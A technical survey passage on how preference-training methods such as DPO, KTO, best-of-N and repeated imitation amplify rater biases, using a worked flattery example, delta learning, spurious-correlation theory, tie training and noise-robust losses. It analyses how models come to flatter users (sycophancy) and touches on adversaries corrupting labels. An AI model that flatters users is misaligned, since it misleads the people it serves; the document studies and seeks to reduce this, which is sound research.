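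With equal weights and β = 1, differentiating KTO's loss directly shows that it still falls as the flattery rate rises from 39%, so 39% can't be the optimum. *Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) disputes this, arguing that KTO with equal weights has the same optimum as DPO and reward-model RL, which would be 39%. It applies DPO's proof to KTO on the ground that their preference models are constructed similarly.

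### Why one round of imitation moves so little

Imitation has an upper limit that the other methods lack. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study generative models that developers retrain on outputs users have picked. Their motivating case is Midjourney, an image generator that shows four pictures for each request and lets the user choose one to enlarge. They assume that the user picks each of K outputs with probability proportional to exp(score), which for two outputs is the Bradley-Terry model.

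Under this assumption, one round of perfect imitation multiplies an output's probability by K times its chance of being picked, so the factor is at most K. For preference pairs, the factor is 2W, twice the output's chance of beating a random rival. In the flattery example, it is 1.14 for flattering answers and 0.94 for plain ones.

One round of imitating chosen answers can at most double the rate of any trait, however biased the raters are. This limit matters most for rare traits. If the reference model flattered in 1% of its answers and raters preferred the flattering answer to a non-flattering one 60% of the time, imitation would raise the rate to 1.2%, while DPO at β = 0.1 would raise it to 37%. If raters always preferred the flattering answer, imitation would raise the rate to just under 2%.

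For a small bias, one round of imitation shifts the trait's log-odds by about as much as the KL-penalised optimum does at penalty strength β = 2, whatever the trait's initial rate p. If the raters' win rate for the trait is ½ + ε, imitation changes p by 2εp(1 − p), which shifts its log-odds by about 2ε. The KL-penalised optimum shifts them by ln[(½ + ε)/(½ − ε)]/β, or about 4ε/β. In the flattery example, where the bias isn't tiny, the exact match is at β = 2.1. At larger values of β, DPO's optimum contains less flattery than the chosen answers do, so DPO weakens the bias in its data. At β = 0.1, DPO's shift in log-odds is about 20 times imitation's.

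Showing the rater more answers changes the result only slightly. The same approximation for K answers gives an equivalent β of K/(K − 1), or 1.33 for Midjourney's four pictures. Ferbach and colleagues prove that as K grows without limit, one round gives exactly the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1. In the flattery example, imitating a choice from 16 answers gives 38.5%, compared with 39.1% for an unlimited number.

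### How imitation catches up

These figures are modest because the raters' choices are partly random. A rater who leans 60/40 towards flattery still picks many plain answers, and the model imitates those too. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning removes this randomness, because a reward model fitted to the same ratings scores every flattering answer 0.41 higher than every plain one, and the selection step always keeps the highest-scoring answer. With 16 draws per prompt, a plain answer is selected only if all 16 are plain. Each draw has a 70% chance of being plain, so this happens 0.3% of the time (0.7^16), and 99.7% of the answers the model learns to imitate are flattering.

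This result does not depend on the size of the raters' bias. A 51/49 preference would give the same 99.7%, because only the ranking of the scores affects the selection.

The result is this extreme because the answers differ only in flattery. If they also varied in quality, with normally distributed scores and a standard deviation of 1 among both flattering and non-flattering answers, a lead of 0.41 would determine the selected answer far less often. Best-of-16 selection would then choose a flattering answer about 46% of the time. The effect would be weaker still if the reward model detected flattery only sometimes.

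Repetition also removes the ceiling. If raters compare fresh pairs from the updated model and the model then imitates the new choices, the flattery rate rises from 30% to 34.2%, 38.7% and 43.4% over the first three rounds and reaches 76% after ten. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when K is very large, t rounds give the KL-penalised optimum at β = 1/t. For pairs, β is about 2/t, so ten rounds should resemble β = 0.2, which gives 76.5%. Twenty rounds reach 97%, slightly more than DPO's 96% at β = 0.1. Repeating DPO also compounds the bias. Ten rounds at β = 1, each with new ratings and the latest model as the reference, end at the same 96% as a single round at β = 0.1.

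Ferbach and colleagues show that each round raises the average of exp(score) by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the average keeps rising as long as outputs differ in score. In the limit, the model produces only the highest-scoring outputs that the original model could produce, in their original proportions. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) allows raters to differ and recovers the same limit when it sets those differences to zero. When some choices are malicious, the average reward may still reach its maximum, but it may also oscillate away from it if those choices run against users' preferences, according to *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025).

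Ferbach and colleagues also tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round their model generated 50,000 images, simulated raters kept 2,500 of them, and the model trained on those. When the score rewarded images that a classifier identified as aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. This bias was strong, since the score gap of up to 5 points corresponds to a 99% preference. In another run the score rewarded the classifier's confidence in its prediction, whatever the class. This score did not favour any class directly, but the class proportions grew increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A trait that accompanies what raters reward can therefore grow in the same way as one they reward directly.

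Mixing in two real images for every selected one stopped the drift. The class proportions stayed roughly equal while the average score still rose. In the flattery example, flattery settles at 32.2%, no matter how many rounds follow, if each round uses two answers from the original reference model for every newly chosen one.

### One formula for the rise in a trait

All these methods reweight the reference model's answers, and the rise in a trait depends on how closely the weights track it. Shapira and colleagues make this exact in two theorems. For one prompt, let g be 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, let s be its score, and let U be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher. With covariances and averages taken over the reference model's answers, and β as the strength of the penalty,

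rise at the KL-penalised optimum = Cov(g, exp(s/β)) / average of exp(s/β)

rise under best-of-N = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1)).

Both results follow from the fact that the trait's new rate is a weighted average of g. When the weights average 1, a weighted average differs from the ordinary average by the covariance between g and the weights. At the KL-penalised optimum, the weight is exp(s/β) divided by its average. Under best-of-N, an answer wins if none of the other N − 1 draws scores higher, which has probability U^(N−1) if scores don't tie at the top. Any of the N draws may be the winner, so the weight is N × U^(N−1). By the same reasoning, imitating chosen answers raises the rate by 2 × Cov(g, W). In the flattery example that is 2 × 0.21 × 0.1, the same 4.2 points as before.

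For a yes/no trait, the formula for the KL-penalised optimum simplifies to

rise = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(s/β) among answers with the trait, m₀ is the average among those without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In the flattery example with β at 1, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.15, so the rise is 0.21 × 0.5/1.15, or 9.1 points.

When β is small, a reference model that rarely flatters can still become much more flattering. If it flatters 1% of the time, p(1 − p) is only 0.0099, but the remaining factor is about 36 at β = 0.1, so flattery rises to 37%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that confidence effectively eliminates the effect, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference model is already confident. At small β, this holds only if the model flatters far less than 1% of the time.

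The direction of the change can also depend on β. When the penalty is strong, the trait becomes more common if its answers score higher on average. As the penalty weakens, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest scores, so a few exceptional answers can reverse the result. Suppose 99% of flattering answers score 0.5 below plain ones and the remaining 1% score 3 above them. Flattery then falls from 30% to 26% at β = 1 but rises to 65% at β = 0.5. A developer who checked only the average scores, or tested only a strong penalty, would miss this increase.

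Shapira and colleagues then trace the score gap back to the raters. If the Bradley-Terry model holds and data are unlimited, the average score gap between flattering and plain answers equals the average log-odds with which raters choose the flattering answer in mixed pairs. This average depends on how strong each preference is as well as how often raters favor flattery. If raters choose each of nine flattering answers 55% of the time, but choose a tenth only 5% of the time because it is absurd, the average log-odds are negative. Flattery then becomes less common under a strong penalty, even though raters usually prefer it. Shapira and colleagues also found that public reward models gave agreement with the user's mistake a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts tested.

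### Comparing methods at the same distance

The 34.2% figure for imitation comes from a model with a KL divergence of about 0.004 nats from the reference model, while the 96% figure for DPO comes from one with a divergence of 1.0 nats. A developer can choose β, τ, N and the number of rounds, so a ranking of the methods at arbitrary settings mostly reflects how far those settings move each model from the reference.

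It is fairer to compare methods at the same divergence. In the original example, every method that raises flattery then reaches the same flattery rate (96% at 1.0 nat), because the answers differ only in flattery and the divergence depends only on the flattery rate. Methods can differ only if the model has something else to learn, and it is then more useful to compare how much each one increases flattery for a given improvement in quality.

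Suppose half of the flattering answers and half of the non-flattering answers are good, and the rest are bad. Raters prefer a good answer to a bad one of the same kind 75% of the time. When quality is equal, they still prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time. The score advantages from quality and flattery add together. The optima are again calculated.

| Method and setting | Good answers | Flattering answers |
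|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50.0% | 30.0% |
| One round of imitating chosen answers | 62.3% | 33.7% |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 2.2 | 62.2% | 34.0% |
| Five rounds of imitating chosen answers | 94.3% | 49.6% |
| Best-of-4 with an accurate reward model | 93.8% | 52.5% |
| IPO, τ = 0.09 | 93.9% | 52.9% |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.4 | 94.0% | 54.1% |
| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.2 | 99.6% | 76.5% |
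| DPO or reward-model RL, β = 0.1 | over 99.9% | 96.1% |

Imitation and DPO are practically tied when the improvement in quality is small, but when it is large, repeated imitation produces about 5 points less flattery than DPO. As bad answers become rare, each is compared mostly with good answers and wins only about a quarter of the time, so the share of bad answers halves with every round. A plain but good answer still wins nearly half of its comparisons, so the share of such answers shrinks much more slowly. The 5-point advantage in this example is small compared with the 62-point gap between 34.2% and 96%.

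The value of β matters far more. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.2 raises the share of good answers by under 6 points and flattery by 22. Lowering it from 0.2 to 0.1 adds less than half a point of quality and another 20 points of flattery. Once nearly all answers are good, quality can barely improve, so further optimisation almost entirely increases flattery. Real quality has more than two levels, so it would level off more gradually, but the same pattern will appear whenever quality nears its maximum before flattery does.

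Matching the divergence gives a similar result for best-of-N. In the earlier case with normally distributed quality scores, best-of-16 moves the model 1.84 nats from the reference model and gives 46% flattery, compared with 48% for the KL-penalised optimum at the same distance. The KL-penalised optimum has the highest average score possible at that distance, but the score includes the raters' bias, so the optimum efficiently raises flattery as well as quality.

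Researchers who want to match distances have to measure them in the trained models. Raheja and Pochhi note that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, so two runs with the same β can end at different distances.

### What the calculations assume

All these figures assume unlimited data, training that reaches the optimum, and pairs drawn from the reference model. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice, and the resulting errors don't all go in the same direction.

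With limited data, a small β magnifies sampling noise as well as real bias. If raters have no preference about flattery and the dataset contains 1,000 mixed pairs, chance alone moves the split at least 2 percentage points from even in about one dataset in five. If flattery wins 52% of the time, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 is 49% flattery, up from 30%, while imitation reaches only 30.8%. The 96% optimum also holds only if the model generalises across pairs that disagree. If it memorises each pair separately, it overfits in the way Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warn of, and the formula no longer predicts its behaviour on new prompts.

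Stopping early usually has the opposite effect. DPO has to shift the log-odds of flattery by about 4 nats to reach 96%, whereas imitation reaches its optimum after a shift of 0.2. A short run may therefore bring imitation close to its optimum but leave DPO well short of its own, so DPO appears to amplify the bias less than the algebra suggests. Shapira and colleagues list a similar limitation for reinforcement learning. Their theorems assume a reward model trained on unlimited comparisons and a perfectly optimised policy, and real systems have neither.

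The source of the pairs can reverse the ranking of the two methods. Suppose the rated answers come from another model that flatters 80% of the time, and raters keep their 60/40 preference. The chosen answers now flatter 83% of the time, and imitation copies that rate, which is far above the 60% that doubling would allow. DPO's optimum depends on how often raters prefer flattery, not on how common flattery is in the data, so at β = 1 the model still flatters 39% of the time.

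## Which traits does a comparison cancel, and which does it pass on?

Imitation copies the habits of whatever model wrote the chosen answers, while DPO learns only from the differences between chosen and rejected answers. DPO therefore shouldn't teach a flaw that both answers in every pair share. But it can teach any trait that is more common among the chosen answers, including one that no rater noticed.

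### A flaw that both answers share

Suppose all the rated answers come from a model that opens 80% of its replies with "Great question!", and raters ignore the opening. The reference model uses it 30% of the time. Perfect imitation of the chosen answers raises the rate to 80%, whereas DPO's optimum leaves it at 30%.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, derive a formula that explains the difference. They assume that the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws from two distributions. DPO's optimum then multiplies each answer's reference probability by

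(probability among chosen answers / probability among rejected answers)^(1/β)

and rescales. This holds even if raters don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. When answers differ only in a yes/no trait, with rate a among chosen answers and b among rejected ones, the odds of the trait grow by a factor of [a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))]^(1/β).

If a trait is equally common in chosen and rejected answers, the factor is 1 and the model's rate doesn't change. If 80% of chosen and 70% of rejected answers have the opening, DPO raises the model's rate from 30% to 42% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 0.1. A trait can spread even if it is rare in the data. With rates of 10% and 5%, imitation would lower the model's rate from 30% to 10%, but DPO would raise it to 47.5% at β = 1 and above 99% at β = 0.1. Imitation reproduces the trait's rate among the chosen answers, while a contrastive objective magnifies the difference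 between the chosen and rejected rates and can push the model's rate far beyond either.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* with an easily counted trait, the number of sections with bold headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, averaged 5.9 such sections per answer before training. The table gives its average afterwards.

| Sections in the training pairs | Fine-tuning on chosen answers | DPO |
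|---|---|---|
| 3 chosen, 3 rejected | 4.4 | 6.1 |
| 3 chosen, 2 rejected | 4.4 | 81.1 |
| 2 chosen, 3 rejected | 2.9 | 1.1 |

When the chosen and rejected answers both had three sections, DPO barely changed the number of sections the model wrote, while imitation moved it towards three. When the chosen answers had one more section than the rejected ones, the DPO model turned nearly every word into a heading. Imitation can also make a model overshoot its data, even though it involves no contrast. Fine-tuning on answers with nine sections produced an average of 24.6.

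The cancellation is also less exact in practice than in the formula, because DPO can lower the probability of what the two answers have in common, as it did in Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment. Cho and colleagues propose a variant, Bounded-DPO, that limits this effect. It mixes some of the reference model's probability into the rejected answer's, so that pushing the rejected answer towards zero brings little further reduction in the loss. For a single pair, they prove that the chosen answer keeps at least a fixed fraction of its reference probability, provided every training step lowers the loss.

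### Learning from two weak answers

Because a comparison cancels the flaws both answers share, a model may be able to learn from answers worse than its own. Geng and colleagues call this the delta learning hypothesis, after the difference in quality (the delta) between the chosen and rejected answers. It predicts that training a stronger model to imitate a weak chosen answer will hurt it, while training it to prefer that answer to an even weaker one can help.

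They started from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and removed every answer from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger. Then they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what remained. Before this training, it averaged 63.9 over eight benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the chosen answers lowered the average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised it slightly, to 64.5.

A larger test used no rater. For each prompt, Geng and colleagues took one answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version, and always labelled the larger model's answer as chosen. DPO on these pairs raised the average score of Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model whose only post-training had been supervised fine-tuning, from 57.2 to 63.4 across eleven benchmarks. The original Tülu 3 preference data, built with much stronger models and GPT-4o as the judge, gave 63.0.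 Even pairs from the 1.5- and 0.5-billion-parameter models, which themselves scored only 45.8 and 34.3, raised the average to 59.3.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports the same split with higher-quality answers. Further fine-tuning on answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered scores on every evaluation in the comparison, but DPO improved the model when the developers paired those answers with ones from a weaker model.

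Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a simple classifier. They represent the student, the two teachers and the correct rule as arrows in a space with many dimensions. A model is more accurate the closer its arrow's direction is to that of the correct rule. Training moves the student's arrow in the direction of the stronger teacher's arrow minus the weaker teacher's, which cancels the errors the teachers share. The remaining errors do harm if they point the same way as the student's own, but random directions rarely line up in a space with many dimensions. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% improve a student that is 80% accurate.

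The proof depends on that randomness, which is doubtful for language models because they train on much the same text and develop similar tendencies. If the stronger teacher flatters more than the weaker one, and the student already tends to flatter, the errors align and training strengthens the student's tendency.

### Traits that no rater asked for

If preference labels record which model wrote each answer, training on them rewards every trait that distinguishes the two models. Some of these traits reflect quality, but the rest might be frequent headings, a stock phrase or a way of laying out equations.

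*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) therefore proposes that in good preference data, no irrelevant trait should help predict which answer is chosen. For a yes/no trait, the best guess is to pick the answer that has it, and to choose at random when both or neither do. If the larger model shows the trait in 90% of its answers and the smaller one in 50%, this guess is right 70% of the time. Comparing only the overall rates can miss a predictive trait, because it may be more common among chosen answers in mathematics but less common in conversation, and the two differences can cancel out.

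Such traits may affect many pairs. In the data for *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), which also paired larger models with smaller ones, comparison with the reference answers could rank only about a fifth of the pairs. In most of the others, both answers were wrong. One may still have been closer to correct, but the label could equally reflect style. Training on the answers from one model pair lowered a stronger student's score on a question-answering test by 1.3 points. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly distinguishes the gap in ability between two models from the gap in quality between a particular pair of their answers, since the first is a poor guide to the second.

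The trait doesn't have to be visible in the data. Blank and colleagues attribute most of the sycophancy that OLMo 3 gained during DPO to pairs of this kind, although *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) found hardly any sycophancy in the pairs themselves.

### When a trait travels with quality

Human ratings can also pass on an irrelevant trait if it tends to accompany good answers. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) analyses this with a log-linear model, which gives each answer a probability proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Causal features determine how good the answer is, while spurious features only correlate with the labels. Under this model, DPO becomes logistic regression on the differences between chosen and rejected answers.

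With one feature of each kind, let q be the chosen answer's lead in quality and t its lead in the trait, and let E denote an average over the training pairs. As long as DPO's margins stay small, training settles at

weight on the trait = (2/β) × [E(q²)E(t) − E(qt)E(q)] / [E(q²)E(t²) − E(qt)²].

Moya and colleagues prove that, in the general version of this formula, either of two channels "generically" gives the trait some weight. The first is mean spurious bias, a non-zero E(t), which means chosen answers have more of the trait on average. The second is correlation leakage, which comes from a non-zero E(qt), meaning the trait and quality go together.

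The exceptions to "generically" matter here because the two terms have opposite signs and can cancel. Suppose E(q²) = E(t²) = 1, E(qt) = 0.6 and E(q) = 0.2. If raters judge quality alone, chosen answers will still have more of the trait on average, with E(t) = 0.12, only because good answers tend to have it. The numerator is then 0.12 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0, so DPO correctly gives the trait no weight.

That result requires the model to measure quality exactly. Suppose its measure contains as much noise as signal, so that E(q²) doubles to 2. DPO then gives the trait a weight of 0.073 × 2/β, almost as much as the 0.078 × 2/β it gives measured quality. Although no rater cared about the trait, it gets this weight because it supplies some of the information about quality that the noisy measure misses. This seems the most likely route for leakage in practice, because a model can count headings perfectly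 but often can't tell whether a proof is right.

More data of the same kind does not remove the reliance on irrelevant features. Moya and colleagues split the error after deployment into a part caused by having too few pairs, which shrinks as the dataset grows, and a part caused by a change in the correlation, which doesn't. They trained a small neural network on pairs in which irrelevant features went with quality, then tested it on pairs with that relationship reversed. It picked the better answer only about 25% of the time. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper by its authors, reports that accuracy stayed there as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

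They also had Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better, but in training, irrelevant details such as the building's age and lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. After DPO, the model chose correctly 92% of the time on hotels similar to those in training, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when they were associated with the worse hotel.

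In this theory, a spurious feature does harm only if its correlation with quality changes. A bias that raters share can do harm without that change, because flattery is a fault even if raters keep liking it. The experiments compare DPO with a modified DPO, so they cannot show whether imitation would have relied less on spurious features.

### Training on ties

The modification adds ties, which are pairs of equally good answers that differ in irrelevant traits, and randomly labels one answer in each pair as chosen. Half the labels then reward the trait and half penalise it. Because the DPO loss is convex, a confident wrong prediction raises the loss more than a confident right one lowers it, so the average loss on ties is lowest when the model is indifferent between the two answers. In the formula, ties increase E(t²) relative to the other terms.

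In the flattery example, adding one tie per mixed pair reduces the raters' preference for flattery from 60% to 55%, which lowers DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 from 96% flattery to 76%. Even nine ties per mixed pair would only lower it to 39%, still above the original 30%.

In the hotel test, ties raised accuracy from 74% to 83% when the details were uninformative and from 64% to 87% when they were misleading, without reducing accuracy on familiar hotels. But in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that tied pairs worsened performance in translation and summarisation unless they changed the loss to give ties their own probability.

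An October follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026), examines which ties are worth using. A tie's effect on the model is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the margin the model already assigns to the pair, so a tie with a margin of zero has no effect. The simplest rule is to train an ordinary DPO model first, then keep the ties with the largest margins in either direction. With 500 ties, this rule gave 92.1% accuracy on misleading hotels, against 74.6% for ties picked at random. In a second task, the developers inserted emojis into answers so that safe answers usually had more of them in training and fewer in the test. The rule gave 68.4% accuracy on this task, against 59.3% for random ties. The method assumes that someone has already collected reliable ties.

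This assumption is weakest when raters share a bias. If they overvalue flattery, they will call two answers equal when the flattering one is slightly worse. A DPO model that has learned their preferences already has a margin of zero on that pair, so training on the tie changes nothing. In the discussion under their post, the authors accept that tie training cannot improve a model beyond the best judgement available for finding ties. It might still help if careful raters pick the ties and hurried ones label everything else.

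### Does the chosen answer matter more than the gap?

Pan and colleagues conclude that DPO learns mainly from the quality of the chosen answers, which appears to directly challenge delta learning. They also trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, using answers that a reward model had sorted into five grades. When they kept the worst answers as the rejected ones, improving the chosen answers from low to best raised the score on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general conversation, from 25.8 to 36.5. The score varied only between 33.6 and 36.5 when they kept the best answers as the chosen ones and changed the grade of the rejected answers.

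The first of these comparisons also widens the gap, so Pan and colleagues tested the gap and the quality of the chosen answers separately. Widening the gap with identical chosen answers added 0.8 to 1.4 points, while improving the chosen answers with about the same gap added 7.1 to 8.7.

Most of this is compatible with Geng and colleagues' findings. In their tests of 21 model pairs, a larger gap helped only up to about 0.55 on a five-point quality scale, and very weak chosen answers gave smaller gains. If most of Pan and colleagues' gaps were already past that point, widening them further would do little. This is plausible but unconfirmed, because the two studies measure quality on different scales. The studies do disagree about how much it helps to improve chosen answers that are already as good as the student's own. Geng and colleagues saw little benefit on their eleven-benchmark average.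 Pan and colleagues saw their largest gains on AlpacaEval 2 and much smaller ones in mathematics, so the choice of benchmark may explain some of the difference.

The papers do disagree about whether the chosen answers limit how far a model can go. Pan and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen answers. Geng and colleagues' results count against this, as does Pan and colleagues' own formula, which at β = 0.1 raises the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities to the tenth power. The bold-heading model went far beyond its chosen answers in this way.

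Contrast turns into imitation when β is 1 and the rejected answers come from the reference model, because the formula's optimum is then exactly the distribution of chosen answers. Pan and colleagues prove something similar for rejected answers drawn afresh from the model during training. The gradient of the log-probability of a model's own answers averages to zero, so the rejected term nearly vanishes while margins are small, leaving fine-tuning on the chosen answers plus a KL penalty. The two methods scored 37.6 and 35.8 on AlpacaEval 2 after training on UltraFeedback. A DPO model trained this way should inherit the flaws of its chosen answers much as an imitator does, so contrast protects against those flaws only when the rejected answers share them.

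Of these experiments, only the one on bold headings varied a trait separately from quality. The finding that the quality of rejected answers matters little therefore doesn't extend to their traits. In the "Great question!" example, lowering the opening's rate among rejected answers from 80% to 70% raised its rate at DPO's optimum from 30% to 99%, with β = 0.1.

### Four cases

What happens to a trait depends on whether both answers have it and on whether raters favour it.

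| | Raters favour the trait | Raters don't care about it |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers have it | Imitation copies it. Contrast cancels it, because raters have no chance to express the preference. | Imitation copies it. Contrast cancels it. |
| Only one answer has it | Imitation copies its raised rate among chosen answers. Contrast magnifies the preference, more so at small β. | Imitation copies its rate among chosen answers. Contrast cancels it if it is equally common on both sides, and magnifies it if the labels track it for some other reason. |

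Contrast has the advantage in the top row, most clearly when the answers come from a model with worse habits than the one being trained. The bottom left is the ordinary case of shared bias. The bottom right is the hardest to catch because questioning the raters would not reveal it. A developer would have to think of the trait first, then compare its rate among chosen and rejected answers separately for each kind of prompt.

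## Do methods that resist random label errors also resist shared bias?

Researchers have designed many preference losses to cope with wrong labels, and several come with proofs. Most of the proofs rely on the assumption that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, whatever the two answers contain. A loss can then undo the average effect of the errors without identifying which labels are wrong. Shared bias violates this assumption because its errors fall on pairs in which only one answer has a particular trait.

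### Correcting for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, suppose that every label flips with a known probability ε, below one half. For one pair, let A be the DPO loss under the correct label and B the loss under the reversed one. Training on recorded labels minimises (1 − ε)A + εB on average, and the unwanted B term pulls the model the wrong way. Their method, robust DPO or rDPO, subtracts it:

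corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss under the recorded label − ε × loss under its reverse] / (1 − 2ε)

If the recorded label is correct, this loss equals [(1 − ε)A − εB] / (1 − 2ε). If it is wrong, A and B swap places. When the two cases are weighted by their probabilities, 1 − ε and ε, the B terms cancel, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]A / (1 − 2ε), which equals A. Statisticians call such a loss unbiased, meaning that random flips don't change its average, not that the raters' tastes are unbiased.

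The correction works only on average. For each pair, it adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to DPO's weight, whether the label is right or wrong. With ε at 0.2, a wrong label at a margin of −2 gets a weight of 1.21 instead of 0.88. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that flipped labels produce larger updates in the wrong direction, and they rely on the more numerous correct labels to outweigh them. That requires a model that generalises across pairs. If the model can memorise a pair, the corrected loss has no minimum, because the subtracted term keeps lowering it as the margin grows.

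Label smoothing, also called conservative DPO or cDPO, adds the reversed loss instead of subtracting it. This lowers DPO's weight on each pair by ε, so training stops increasing a pair's margin once it reaches ln[(1 − ε)/ε], or 1.39 at ε = 0.2. Like IPO's fixed target, this limits the damage from any one pair. But smoothing doesn't correct flipped labels, and with unlimited data it has the same effect as randomly flipping the labels a second time with probability ε.

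In the earlier example of random errors, raters would prefer the better answer 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score gap of 1, but a fifth of the labels flip, so it wins only 64% of the recorded comparisons. With unlimited data, DPO learns a gap of 0.57, cDPO learns a gap of 0.34, and rDPO recovers the full gap of 1.

None of these methods reverses the ranking, and a small β makes up for most of the lost gap. If half of the reference model's answers are good, DPO's optimum at β = 0.1 gives good answers 99.7% of the time despite the flipped labels, and cDPO's gives them 96.6% of the time. Imitation improves much less, reaching 61.6% with clean labels and 56.9% with flipped ones. A small β turns any consistent preference in the labels into near-certainty, which protects DPO from random errors but also magnifies a shared bias.

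Ray Chowdhury and colleagues also bound how far rDPO falls short of the best achievable reward. For a log-linear model with d parameters and n training pairs, the shortfall is at most of order √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε). At a flip rate of ε, reaching a given quality takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as with clean labels, which is 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. The bound assumes that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the reference model's answers vary enough to reveal the effect of every feature, and that ε is known. In practice, developers have to tune ε.

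### Losses that need no flip rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid having to know ε by using a symmetric loss, whose values at m and −m always add up to the same constant K. One example is the sigmoid loss, 1 − σ(m), for which K is 1. If ℓ is such a loss, its average over random flips is

(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε[K − ℓ(m)] = (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK.

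Flips shrink the loss and add a constant, but neither change moves its minimum. KTO's loss on a single answer has the same shape.

In exchange for resisting random label errors, a model trained with a symmetric loss learns only which answer raters prefer more often, not by how much. If 60% of raters prefer an answer, the loss is lowest when the model's preference for it grows without limit, so the minority's choices don't affect the optimum. KTO's optimum also always gives the majority's answer.

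The proof that this improves the model assumes that most raters prefer whichever answer is truly better. Shared bias can make that assumption false. In the earlier example, an answer that was half a point worse but gained 1 point from the bias won 62% of the time. A symmetric loss would preserve that incorrect ranking.

Nishimori and colleagues aim to cover some systematic errors, such as those of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's answers to an older model's, and their analysis replaces unequal error rates with an average rate. But their noise model requires every error rate to be below one half, which excludes this annotator. If GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of pairs, the annotator's average error rate is only 20%, but the rate is 100% on the pairs where the older model's answer is better. A model could fit all of this annotator's labels perfectly by learning to recognise GPT-4's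 style.

*Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes UDPO, which builds the chance of a flipped label into the predicted probability of each recorded label. When a label strongly contradicts the model, the chance of a flip accounts for it, and the gradient fades to zero. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had rejected what amounts to the same loss because its average differs from the clean DPO loss. But its minimum is still in the right place, which matters more for the finished model.

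Wang and colleagues prove that overestimating the flip rate does no harm. In the proof, they assume that, without flips, everyone would choose the same answer in each pair. If opinion really splits 60/40, assuming a flip rate of 40% means treating the entire minority as mistaken.

Distributionally robust DPO (Dr. DPO) controls how much training relies on each pair, using optimisation techniques that prepare a model for data somewhat different from its training data. Wang and colleagues consider it only partly tolerant of noise. A related method, Group-DRO, gives more weight to groups of raters whom the model serves badly, which does little about a bias that every group shares. Group-DRO removed only 4% to 18% of a planted bias in tests by Ferrara and colleagues.

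### RLHF and DPO with the same wrong labels

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) compares RLHF with DPO when someone may inspect the data and change up to a fraction α of the labels. The reward in RLHF is a weighted sum of known features, and the model in DPO is log-linear. In both cases, training amounts to logistic regression on the difference in features between two answers. RLHF estimates the weights in the reward, while DPO estimates β times the change in the model's own weights, which plays the same role.

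Wrong labels therefore affect both bounds through the same error term. Random flips alone contribute a part that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Chosen corruptions add a part that more data does not reduce. This part is proportional to √α, or to α if the reference data cover every feature well.

The theory doesn't support ranking RLHF above DPO for resistance to wrong labels. The two bounds differ in how much of the range of possible answers the data must cover. RLHF needs coverage relevant to the model it is compared with, while DPO needs coverage for every model in its class, which is often much more demanding. RLHF's advantage comes from a cautious variant that optimises the worst case within the reward's margin of error, which standard PPO training doesn't do. These are also upper bounds, so a method with a larger bound won't necessarily perform worse.

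Unlike the theories of random label flips, this one can account for shared bias. In the flattery example, moving raters from indifference to a 60/40 preference changes a tenth of the labels on mixed pairs, or 4.2% of all labels. An adversary allowed to change 4.2% of labels could make the same changes, so the bound leaves a lasting error for both methods.

### Flips early in training

These results concern well-fitted models, but developers often stop training sooner. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse DPO, IPO and a related method with a hinge loss after a limited number of training steps. They assume that the model's internal representations of two kinds of example form separate clusters. If the clusters are tight and far apart and there is enough data, the model ranks nearly all new pairs correctly until the flip rate nears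 50%. If the clusters overlap more, the amount of data needed grows quickly.

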